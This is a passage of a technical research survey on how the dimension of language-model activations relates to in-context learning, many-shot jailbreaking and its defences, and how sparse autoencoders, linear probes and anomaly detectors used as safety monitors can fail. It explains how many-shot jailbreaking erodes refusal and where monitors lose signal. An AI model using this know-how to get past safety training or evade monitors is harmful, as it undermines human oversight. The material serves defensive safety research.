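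For a direct test, researchers would look for directions in which last-token activations vary with ten examples but not with two. They would remove the variation along those directions from the ten-example activations and let the model finish its computation. If the extra directions matter, accuracy should fall towards its two-example level, and further than when the same amount of variance is removed along other directions. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) offers some guidance on where to intervene. It reports causal interventions in Gemma-2-2B showing that lower layers build up a representation of each example using the examples before it, and that the model combines these representations afterwards.

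A drop in accuracy would show that the model needs the information in those directions, but not that it needs a larger number of directions. Testing whether the number itself matters would require packing the same information into fewer directions, in a form that later layers could still use. Matsutani and colleagues' results suggest this would be difficult, because a map's usefulness seems to depend on where in the activations it lies.

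## Dimension and many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a model's ability to learn from examples to undermine its safety training. The attacker puts a new harmful request after many made-up examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. As the number of examples grows, the model becomes more likely to comply with a request it would refuse if it appeared without the examples.

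### How the attack strengthens with more examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), mostly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. On requests involving deception, the model gave harmful replies about 1% of the time with 8 examples, 51% with 128, and 73% with 205.

They also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful replies, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives them. This can show an attack getting stronger even when it almost never succeeds. With *n* examples in the prompt, the average followed a power law:

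NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the NLL falls, and K is a floor. For illustration, let C = 2, α = 0.3 and K = 0. (Real values can be in the hundreds, because every token of a long reply adds to the total.)

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the reply | Probability if C doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 37% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 61% | 37% |
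| 256 | 0.38 | 68% | 47% |

The last column matters because safety training mostly raised C and left α about the same, even when Anil and colleagues trained models on the attack itself. Doubling C here only means the attacker needs about ten times as many examples for the same effect.

Results for recent models are harder to interpret. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that no 256-example prompts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts, so we don't know how the model itself would have responded.

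### The proposed link to dimension

The argument that dimension helps explain the attack has three premises:

1. Examples in a prompt raise the dimension of the model's activations.
2. The attack works through the same in-context learning that examples produce on harmless tasks.
3. The added dimension is what weakens refusal.

The evidence that examples raise dimension is mixed. Measured across prompts, dimension stops rising after a few examples. Within a single prompt, it might fall from the start, because repeating one format hundreds of times makes the text easier to predict, and predictable texts tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension.

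The attack is in-context learning in the broad sense, but the argument holds only if findings about harmless tasks carry over to the attack. Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six harmless sets of questions, and take this as some evidence of a related mechanism. But many different processes produce power laws, so similar curves are weak evidence. A better test is to weaken the attack and see whether ordinary in-context learning also gets worse.

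### Training a model to resist the attack

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, ran a version of this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 4,000 prompts. Some were attacks that ended with the assistant responding properly, and others were ordinary conversations or number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve in-context learning. They also tried input sanitising, which deletes any special markers in the user's text that show who is speaking. Attackers can get around this by inventing their own markers, so half of the training attacks used invented ones.

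After fine-tuning, harmful replies no longer became more likely on three of the four test sets as the number of examples rose to the maximum that fit in the context. On the other set they still did, but the increase was half as steep as with sanitising alone. With 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, a judge model rated 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 100% after fine-tuning. On the hardest set of harmful requests, the share rated appropriate rose from 56% to 98%. Combining fine-tuning with sanitising worked best overall.

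This contradicts Anil and colleagues' finding that training leaves α unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery believe the invented markers explain the different result, because without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

After fine-tuning, the model was still capable of ordinary in-context learning. Given up to 64 examples of a task labeling strings of ones and zeros, with no instructions, it performed essentially as well as before. Its score on a standard conversation benchmark fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73. The main loss was in long, harmless chats, where a judge model comparing replies side by side preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model explained less and made fewer lists, though the judges found its replies just as appropriate when they rated them one at a time.

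So a model can mostly stop learning from examples to comply with harmful requests and still learn a harmless task from them. This suggests the two abilities are at least partly separable, though they may share some mechanisms. The conclusion rests on one harmless task and a context of 8,192 tokens. On the hardest set, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples.

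The fine-tuned model would also help test the link to dimension. If the attack adds as many directions to its activations as to the original model's, then adding directions is not enough to weaken refusal.

### How added dimension could weaken refusal

One possible mechanism is dilution. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts lower the cosine between a model's last-token activation and its refusal direction, which is associated with refusing requests. This cosine is the activation's component along the refusal direction divided by the activation's length, so it can fall because the component shrinks or because the activation grows in other directions. Llama models rescale each activation before each attention or feed-forward block, so growth in other directions could weaken the refusal signal that reaches later layers.

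Suppose the refusal component has length 1 and the whole activation has length 2, which makes the cosine 0.5. If the examples add enough in other directions to bring the total length to 3, the cosine falls to 0.33 with no change in the refusal component. The cosine falls by the same amount whether the extra length lies along one direction or a hundred, so dilution doesn't really support a role for dimension.

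Refusal can also depend on more than one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a Llama 3 model to refuse using ten directions. Jailbreak prompts reduced the activations' alignment with five of them by 10% to 58%. An attack can therefore affect several directions at once, but suppressing existing directions is different from adding new ones.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the link. Its defence adds one example of a refused request after the attacker's final request, which substantially reduces the attack's success rate. Attention heads can't draw on later tokens, so the defence doesn't change the activations for anything up to and including the attacker's request. The model therefore refuses more often even though any dimension that the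 attack added to that part of the prompt is still there.

High dimension within the attacker's text is therefore not enough to make the model comply. The dimension of last-token activations could still matter, because the defence changes which token comes last. (Chen and colleagues say that their example pulls the activation of the harmful request back towards refusal. That can't be literally true of the request's own tokens, so the effect must come from later ones.)

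### Dimension levels off too early

The biggest problem for the link is that dimension stops rising too early. In Janapati and Ji's experiments, it stopped rising by about 10 examples, while nearly all of the increase in Claude 2.0's harmful replies came after 8 examples. If dimension is no longer rising, it can't explain why the attack keeps getting stronger.

A defender of the link could reply that these results come from different models and tasks. Janapati and Ji used Llama models and questions with short, fixed answers. They also stopped at 20 examples, so dimension might start rising again between 20 and 200. The attack also doesn't always need so many examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model Llama-3.1-70B began to adopt undesirable personas after only a few.

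The mismatch is also smaller if we look at the NLL instead of the rate of harmful replies. On the illustrative curve, the NLL falls by 1.62 between 1 and 256 examples, and 1.00 of that comes in the first ten. If dimension rose on the same schedule, the rise after ten examples would be easy to miss in noisy data. Still, the probability of a harmful reply goes from 37% to 68% after those first ten examples, so a theory of the attack has to explain that increase. The timing counts against the link, but to settle the question someone would have to measure dimension and compliance on the same prompts.

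### Evidence that accumulates along one direction

Bigelow and colleagues have a rival account that doesn't require dimension to grow. They treat the model as having a degree of belief in each of two ways of behaving, such as answering as a normal assistant or as a psychopath. Each example is evidence for one of them. After N examples, the log odds of the undesirable behaviour are

log odds = b + γN^p

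where b is the starting point (very negative for a model with good safety training), γ is the strength of the evidence, and p is between 0 and 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples from five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality, including psychopathy and narcissism. They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations at one layer. Within a moderate range, doubling the vector's length doubled the change in the log odds, and the effects of steering and examples added together. The fitted equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

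The high correlation is little evidence about dimension. The log odds of a yes-or-no answer are a single number, so an equation with one variable could fit them well no matter how many directions the model uses internally. The steering results are more informative because they show that moving activations along one direction can substitute for adding or removing examples.

A simple model shows how this could work. Let b = −6, γ = 1.5 and p = 0.3. Suppose last-token activations vary equally along 100 directions because the final requests differ. Suppose also the examples push every activation along one more direction, in proportion to the evidence so far.

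| Examples | Log odds | Probability of complying | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | −3.0 | 5% | 100 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 49% | 100 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 87% | 100 |

The participation ratio stays the same because the activations for all prompts with the same number of examples shift by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes this shift. A TwoNN estimate wouldn't change either, since the distances between points stay the same. The U-statistic, which doesn't subtract the mean, would fall as the attack got stronger. If the strength of the evidence varied between prompts, the activations would vary along at most one additional direction.

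Anil and colleagues' toy model also needs no extra directions. In this model, an attention head averages one vector from each example, and the rest of the network uses only this average. As the number of examples n grows, the average converges, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with a gap proportional to 1/n, which is a power law. Across prompts with different random examples, the variance of the average shrinks by the same factor in every direction, so the average's participation ratio stays the same. The toy model can't fully explain the results, since its exponent is always 1, while the exponents of real models varied with their size.

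Chen and colleagues come closest to observing the geometry of the attack in real models. They put between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the last-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They projected these onto the two directions along which activations for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts varied most. With one example, the activations lay on the harmful side. They moved steadily as the number increased, and with 16 examples they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side.

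This fits the one-direction account, but a projection onto two directions shows how far the activations moved, not their dimension. Some of the movement may be unrelated to harm, since Matsutani and colleagues found that activations also shift systematically as harmless examples accumulate.

Chen and colleagues explain the movement by comparing the examples to steps of fine-tuning on harmful data. However, their formula for the shift averages the examples' contributions instead of adding them up. Unless the step size grows with the number of examples, the formula predicts that the shift will level off as more examples are added.

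Some evidence also counts against a single fixed direction. Bigelow and colleagues recomputed their steering vector from prompts that already contained examples. After one example, the new vector pointed in a noticeably different direction and steered the model less effectively than the original did at the same length. They don't have an explanation for this. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) investigates a similar change over the course of a conversation.

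Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to block the attack by steering, but every version either had no effect or also disrupted normal in-context learning. Their vectors mostly represented who was speaking rather than whether a request was harmful, so a better-chosen direction might have worked.

### Intrinsic dimension as a sign of jailbreaks

Two groups have used intrinsic dimension to detect jailbreaks, though neither varied the number of examples in a prompt. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues estimated the dimension of the cloud of token activations within each prompt at every layer of Llama 3 8B, then trained a linear classifier on these values (*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, 2025). For prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, the classifier separated malicious prompts from harmless ones with 90% to 94% accuracy on three collections,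 compared with 53% to 80% for Llama Guard, a model built to flag unsafe text.

The classifier can use any pattern across the layers, so this result doesn't mean that malicious prompts have a higher dimension. It may also have learned other differences between the texts. In one collection, the malicious prompts came from a set of jailbreaks and the harmless ones from the Pile, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the kind of text. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty about the next token did better on two of the three collections. Short prompts were harder to classify, and on one collection accuracy was only 59% to 68% for prompts under 500 tokens.

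*CURVALID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported an average local intrinsic dimension of 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones. As written, the paper's formula multiplies the usual estimate by the number of neighbours, so the ratio between these figures is more meaningful than their values. The activations came from a small separate network, not from the language model under attack. The researchers had trained this network to tell four collections of harmless prompts apart, so a high value may only mean that a prompt doesn't resemble any of them. They also left out attacks that use multiple examples.

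They also estimated a single dimension for all the words in a prompt. It had a correlation of 0.92 with the prompt's length and didn't distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Many-shot prompts are very long, so in a study of such attacks they could easily appear to have a high dimension just because of their length.

### Measuring dimension and compliance together

No study seems to have measured how dimension changes as the number of examples in a many-shot jailbreak increases. An experiment could compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned to resist the attack, using three sets of prompts: one in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, one in which it refuses the same requests, and one in which it answers harmless questions. The sets should match in length and end with the same requests, and each should have the same number of prompts at every example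 count, from zero to at least a hundred.

The researchers would then record whether the model complies and estimate the dimension of its last-token activations with two methods, such as a centred and bias-corrected participation ratio and GRIDE at several scales. If the link is right, dimension should keep rising well past ten examples when the assistant complies. It should rise less when the assistant refuses, and less in the fine-tuned model.

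The last step is to intervene. Two changes to the activations would separate the competing accounts:

- **Remove the average shift.** Subtract the difference between the average activation with many examples and the average with few. This moves the whole cloud back but leaves its dimension unchanged.
- **Remove the added variation.** As in the test proposed for harmless tasks, remove the variation that appears only with many examples. This lowers the dimension but leaves the average where it was.

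If refusal returns only when the researchers remove the added variation, the extra directions matter. If it returns only when they remove the shift, the one-direction account is much more likely.

The experiment would also need controls, because removing anything from a model's activations can change its behaviour. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used good controls in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with corrupted examples, then replaced part of the model's activations with those from intact prompts. Copying a subspace of about 70 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying the remaining 4,000 or so dimensions recovered none. Copying random subspaces of about 70 dimensions had little effect. In the jailbreaking experiment, the model should still comply after an equally large component is removed along other directions.

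## Sparse autoencoders with a fixed number of active features

A sparse autoencoder could be used for monitoring because it turns each activation into a short list of features that people can interpret. If one feature is active mainly when a web page contains hidden instructions for an AI agent, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever that feature appears, or pass the whole list to a small classifier. But if the autoencoder keeps only the K strongest features, it would drop this one whenever K others were stronger. This would happen more often late in a text if later activations contained more features.

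### How an SAE limits the number of features

An SAE's encoder multiplies an activation by a learned matrix to give each feature in the dictionary a score, then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results, along with a fixed vector called the bias. Training brings this sum as close as possible to the original activation.

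SAE designs differ in which scores they keep. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero, and its training adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the positive scores. A feature stays active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so λ controls the number of active features indirectly. The penalty also shrinks the scores of the features that stay active. To avoid this, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps the K largest scores.

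*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes BatchTopK, which keeps the nK largest scores in a training batch of n activations. With K = 20, one activation might get 5 features and another 60. After training, BatchTopK keeps every score above a fixed threshold.

| Design | What limits the active features | Same number for every token? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A penalty on the sum of the scores | No |
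| JumpReLU | A penalty on the number of active features | No |
| TopK | Only the K largest scores survive | Yes |
| BatchTopK | An average of K in training, then a threshold | No |

Only TopK uses the same number of features for every activation. If later activations had more high-scoring features, the other three designs would use more features there. A trained BatchTopK SAE could use more than its average of K features per activation throughout a long text.

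There is also no sharp point at which K becomes too small. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, it gives an error of about 0.42 with K = 32 and 0.34 with K = 128, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation.

### The assumption that tokens are independent

Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs have the wrong expectations about text. An SAE's training objective adds up one term per token, and each term combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity cost R that depends only on that token's scores, *z*. Minimising this total is equivalent to finding the most probable scores under a prior, which is a set of expectations held before seeing the data. Adding costs corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so for T tokens the prior is

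P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

The prior is a product of factors that all have the same form, so under it, tokens are independent and the distribution of active features is the same at the fifth token as at the five-thousandth. Tokens in real text are not independent, since a document about ferries tends to stay about ferries. If the number of concepts in an activation grows with context, the distribution of active features also changes with position.

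But a ReLU SAE can depart from its prior. If an activation has 60 strong components, the SAE can use 60 features for it, wherever it occurs in the text. Only TopK requires the same number of features for every activation. When Lubana and colleagues analyse BatchTopK, they treat the whole text as one batch, which fixes the average number of features over the text but lets the SAE use few early and many later.

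Encoding each token independently could have another drawback, because an SAE has to describe the topic again at every token, using some of its limited active features on information that earlier tokens already established. Luo and colleagues tested whether earlier features would help by adding a weighted copy of an earlier token's features to each reconstruction from a trained SAE, with one learned weight per feature. Features from the previous token removed 0.89% of a BatchTopK SAE's error on the small model Pythia-160M, and about 0.40% on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, features from 16 tokens back removed only about 0.02%. Features from unrelated text removed nothing, so the effect is real but tiny. However, this correction can only repeat an earlier feature, while a more flexible method could use one feature to predict a different one.

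### What happens when the budget is too small

Proposition 4.2 in Lubana and colleagues' paper concerns activations that lie on a smooth surface. Let m be the surface's local dimension at some point, meaning the number of independent directions in which one can move along it from there. If K is less than m and the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, some nearby points must have different sets of active features.

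If an SAE used the same K features across a patch of surface with more than K dimensions, only those features' K scores could vary, so all its reconstructions of the patch would lie in a flat region of at most K dimensions. The patch doesn't fit in such a region, so the SAE would reconstruct some points badly, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate.

Suppose the activations fill a flat disc and K = 1. Each feature can reconstruct only the points along one line from the bias, so the SAE has to cover the disc with many features, like the spokes of a wheel. Two neighbouring points on different spokes have no features in common. With K = 2, the same two features can reach every point on the disc, and moving across it changes only their scores. (The main text states the proposition for K ≤ m. The disc shows that this is slightly too strong, and the proof covers only K < m.)

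Because of switching, a monitoring rule based on one feature could flag one harmful request and miss another that the model represents almost identically.

The assumption of accuracy is important, however, because an SAE that tolerates some error can treat a small enough patch as a single point and never switch. In Lubana and colleagues' tests, BatchTopK left 21% to 28% of the variance unexplained, so it could lose a lot of local variation without splitting anything, which might be just as bad for a monitor.

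The active features can also switch when K is large enough. For example, a winding curve has a local dimension of 1, but an SAE with K = 5 may still use different features at each bend.

A small budget can also change which features an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes training SAEs on artificial data with known features, 11 of which were active on average. With a budget of 11, the SAE recovered the true features exactly. With a budget of 18, it mixed some of them together but still learned many correctly. With a budget of 5, it blended features that tended to occur together, which affected every feature it learned. A feature that appeared to detect requests for weapons might then also respond to ordinary chemistry. If the budget were too small only at late positions, the damage might be smaller, since the SAE would still learn from early ones.

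### Why growth in dimension doesn't show that K is too small

Lubana and colleagues connect the proposition to their finding that the U-statistic of the cloud across texts rises with position. But the U-statistic is an effective dimension, and the proposition is about local dimension. These can be very different:

| Cloud | Effective dimension | Local dimension | K needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 perpendicular features, one active at a time | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
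| An evenly filled 10-dimensional ball | 10 | 10 | About 10 |

The first cloud has a hundred times the effective dimension of the second but needs only a tenth as many active features. Something similar could happen in real text. Suppose later activations encode the topic, and the SAE has a separate feature for each of 1,000 topics. Across many texts, the topics could add hundreds of dimensions to the cloud of activations, but each activation would need only one more active feature.

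Lubana and colleagues conclude only that SAEs can fail if the number of accumulated concepts exceeds K, the fixed number of active features. Showing that this happens would require comparing K with the local dimension at different positions.

Existing estimates of intrinsic dimension don't settle whether a small K is enough. For last-token activations, they mostly run from about five to a few tens, while Luo and colleagues use K = 20 and some other recent SAEs use K = 128. These ranges overlap, and the estimators tend to give values that are too low. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, found much lower local dimensions, between 2.6 and 3.8, in clusters of activations for months, weekdays and chemical elements. However, they first reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which can distort distances,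 so this is weak evidence that a small K is enough.

### Reconstruction error by position

A more direct test checks whether an SAE's error rises as a text goes on. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, includes this test for texts of 1,024 tokens. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, the error for the residual stream was close to zero at the first few tokens, then rose rapidly before gradually levelling off. The error for attention outputs followed a similar path but was essentially flat after 100 tokens. For feed-forward outputs, the error peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

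Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct, and suggested that these tokens' activations contain more features. They used contexts of only 64 tokens, and most of the early rise would occur within that length.

We would expect this rise if later activations contained more features, but it has other possible explanations. For example, later activations may vary more. If their variance doubled and the SAE still failed to reconstruct the same share of it, the error would double too.

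Another explanation is that SAEs can easily memorise the beginnings of texts. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that SAEs reconstruct common short sequences of tokens with less error and fewer active features. An activation at the third position depends on at most three tokens of text, so it is much more likely to have occurred often in the SAE's training data than one at the 300th position, where almost every context is new.

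The error also levels off, whereas it should keep rising if features kept accumulating and the SAE couldn't represent them all. However, a JumpReLU SAE can use more features at some positions than at others, so its error could stay flat even as the number of active features grows. A TopK SAE can't, so it is better suited to this test. Researchers could train TopK SAEs with budgets of 32 and 64 and compare their errors at each position, as a share of the variance there. If a fixed budget is the problem, doubling K should reduce the error more at late positions than at early ones. The texts should be far longer than 1,024 tokens, since many-shot prompts are.

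### Separating context from new information

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative to standard SAEs called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention module computes the predictable part by comparing the current activation with earlier ones in the same text and taking a weighted average of their features. This part can use any number of features. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE then describes the remainder. The sparsity limit applies only to this novel part, so the method doesn't assume that whole activations are independent of each other.

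They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared its normalised reconstruction error with that of a BatchTopK SAE:

| Text | BatchTopK | Temporal Feature Analysis | Predictable part trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.34 |
| Web text | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.36 |
| Code | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.38 |

It did better on stories, the same on web text and slightly worse on code. If standard SAEs were losing a lot of contextual information because their number of active features is limited, exempting that information from the limit should have helped more.

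The method's main advantage was that its features better reflected the structure of a text. In 50 synthetic stories with sudden changes of scene, the predictable features were much more alike for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Standard SAE features showed little similarity even within an event. In 1,000 chat conversations, only the predictable features clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. The method also gave some control over Gemma's next-word predictions. When the model processed a random walk on a three-by-three grid of words, swapping in another word's predictable features changed the predictions as expected for four of the nine words. Swapping standard SAE features essentially never worked.

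Some of these gains may come from averaging alone. The predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so it will usually change more slowly than features computed from one token at a time. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to tell which subject each token came from. The classifier scored 0.79 with all the features of a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 0.91 with a running average of the same features, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the standard SAE's features contained a lot of information about the subject, but it was spread over many tokens, and a monitor could recover it by averaging, without a larger K.

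The predictable part also shows that activations can have many active features and still have a low dimension. It used about 2,000 dictionary entries, but its effective rank was only 20 to 30, compared with around 400 for the novel part.

### Features with a memory

Two other designs let features carry over between tokens. Temporal SAEs, from Bhalla and colleagues (2026), reserve some of the dictionary for high-level features and train these to stay similar from one token to the next. Luo and colleagues' persistent SAEs instead learn how long each feature should last. If feature *j* has a new score a at token *t*, its stored value h is

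h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here λ_j is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty λ above. When λ_j is 0.9, about 35% of the stored value remains after ten tokens. When it is 0.13, roughly the median in Pythia-160M, 13% remains after one token. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the stored values.

The budget of K = 20 applies only to new scores, so around 500 stored values can be above zero at once. To make the comparison fair, Luo and colleagues also let each decoder use only the 20 largest values per token. These are the shares of variance each design explained:

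| Design | Pythia, 20 values | Pythia, all values | Gemma, 20 values | Gemma, all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Temporal SAE | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.238 | 0.913 | 0.294 | 0.623 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that persistent SAEs reconstruct as well as standard ones with the same budget, although the persistent SAE was slightly worse than BatchTopK in both 20-value comparisons. Even with all its stored values, it gained only 0.002 on Pythia and lost 0.004 on Gemma. This is further evidence that a budget of 20 excludes little information that earlier tokens could supply, at least over the 256-token sequences they trained on.

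Temporal Feature Analysis relied on thousands of values and did badly when restricted to 20. Even without that restriction, it did worse than BatchTopK, unlike in Lubana and colleagues' tests. Luo and colleagues trained it on half as many tokens, which may have hurt its performance because its attention module alone had about a billion parameters.

Memory could still be useful for monitoring. Luo and colleagues took records of AI agents at work, some containing a prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that the agent reads). They kept only failed attacks, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by detecting the agent's bad behaviour. They ran Gemma-2-2B on the records and trained classifiers on its SAE features at the last token of the suspicious text. Standard SAE features gave a strong signal there, but the classifiers' accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens.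 The persistent SAE's slowest features kept a clearer signal. Pushing Gemma's activations in a direction built from these features also made it more likely to answer yes when asked whether an injection had occurred.

But a monitor that checks every token can raise an alarm when the injection appears and record it, so it doesn't need to detect the injection 350 tokens later. Slow features would be more useful for detecting attacks that no single token reveals, such as one that builds up over many turns.

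### One list of features for a whole passage

Some newer SAEs describe a whole passage at once. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the activations over a span of text, such as a conversation turn, and trains a BatchTopK SAE with K = 128 on the averages. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chunks of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each chunk gets a single list of about 128 features, instead of a separate list for every token.

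These SAEs could use far fewer features per text, but more of the features they learned were meaningful. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% stood for a concept rather than a particular word or format, compared with 17.2% for a token-level BatchTopK SAE with the same K. They were also better than token-level SAEs at detecting when a model switches approaches in its written reasoning. With telltale words such as "wait" removed, they detected 66% of these cases, compared with under 5% for the token-level SAEs. Changing which activations an SAE has to reconstruct can therefore greatly change what it learns, even when K stays the same.

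Wang and colleagues also trained a version to predict the average activation of the neighbouring chunk instead of its own. Given one passage, it ranked another from the same document among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, even though the two shared few words. The best token-level SAE did so 64.1% of the time.

However, averaging can weaken the signal from a short harmful passage, as it did for Google's probes on long prompts. A harmful sentence of 20 tokens makes up only about 4% of a 512-token chunk, so its features could fall below the threshold after averaging.

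## Probes and anomaly detectors with fixed directions

A linear probe reads only one fixed direction, so it can't run out of features the way an SAE can. If later activations vary in more directions, the probe's scores change only to the extent that the new variation lies along the probe's direction. Anomaly detectors look for anything unusual, so they are much more sensitive to variation in any new direction.

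### When new directions hurt a probe

Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for both harmless and harmful texts, and the two averages are 3 apart. Suppose also that a longer context adds a variance of 1 along each of 200 new directions, oriented at random in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The share of a direction's variance that falls along the probe is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which averages 1/4,000. The new directions therefore add 200/4,000 = 0.05 to the variance of the scores. This raises the standard deviation to √1.05, or about 1.025, so the distance between the averages falls from 3 standard deviations to 3/1.025 = 2.93.

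One new direction that coincides with the probe's does far more damage, because it adds 1 to the variance of the scores and cuts the separation to 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. Randomly oriented variation would need a total variance of 4,000 to have the same effect. On average, the damage depends on the total variance of the new directions and how they line up with the probe, not on how many there are, so a rise in participation ratio is a poor predictor of whether a probe will get worse.

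Real variation isn't randomly oriented. For example, a probe for cyber attacks probably responds a little to any discussion of security, and the amount of such discussion could vary a lot between long technical documents. Training gives some protection, though. With the usual squared penalty on large weights, a linear probe's weights are a weighted sum of its training activations, so variation perpendicular to all of them doesn't change the probe's output.

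A probe can also fail without any growth in dimension. If a longer context moved every activation one standard deviation towards the harmful side, a false-alarm rate of 1% would rise to about 9%, though the dimensionality of the activations would not change.

### Detectors that flag anything new

An anomaly detector learns what normal activations look like and flags those that deviate, so it needs no harmful examples. One design finds the directions along which harmless activations vary most. It then removes a new activation's components along those directions and measures the squared length of what remains, called the energy outside those directions.

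Suppose the detector keeps 100 directions, including the probe's, and short harmless texts have a variance of 0.01 along each of the other 3,900. The energy outside the kept directions then averages 39, and a threshold of about 41 gives false alarms on 1% of these texts. The 200 new directions from the previous example would add about 195 to this energy.

| What a longer context adds | Probe: false alarms | Probe: harmful texts caught | Detector: false alarms |
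|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 75% | 1% |
| One random direction | 1.0% | 75% | 19% |
| 200 random directions | 1.2% | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| One direction along the probe | 5.0% | 68% | 1% |

The anomaly detector and the probe fail under opposite conditions. Of the monitors discussed so far, the detector is the most vulnerable to growth in dimension. The relevant cloud of activations is the one across texts, because a monitor applies the same threshold to many texts.

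Several detectors for language models use versions of this idea. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes one that finds the main direction of variation among safe prompts and scores a new prompt by how far its last-token activation deviates from that direction. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next and divides each coordinate's deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation on clean text. After squaring, a deviation of a given size counts 100 times as much in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 as in one where it is 1.

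Low-variance directions get this extra weight because unusual inputs often stand out there. In a test on medical images, *MaRS* (2026) found that unfamiliar images deviated more than familiar ones, and that this increase was 1.64 times larger in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones. But if long harmless texts also add variation in low-variance directions, the weighting will magnify it.

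*Renormaly* (2026), a detector for images, offers a possible remedy. It takes a few verified normal examples from a new setting and stops counting the variation they share as a deviation. Covering 200 new directions this way would take at least 201 harmless long texts. These are easy to collect, but the detector would then also miss harmful deviations along those directions.

### Directions that reverse their meaning

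These calculations assume that a direction keeps its meaning as the context grows. But *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this meaning can reverse within a few turns.

The team wrote yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise its performance, they subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score for each question and added up the differences. If this margin is negative, the probe scored the non-factual answers higher overall.

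In a warm-up experiment, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with false answers. The margin for other questions turned negative. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Perhaps these directions tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. For the main experiments, they therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that followed the truth in both settings.

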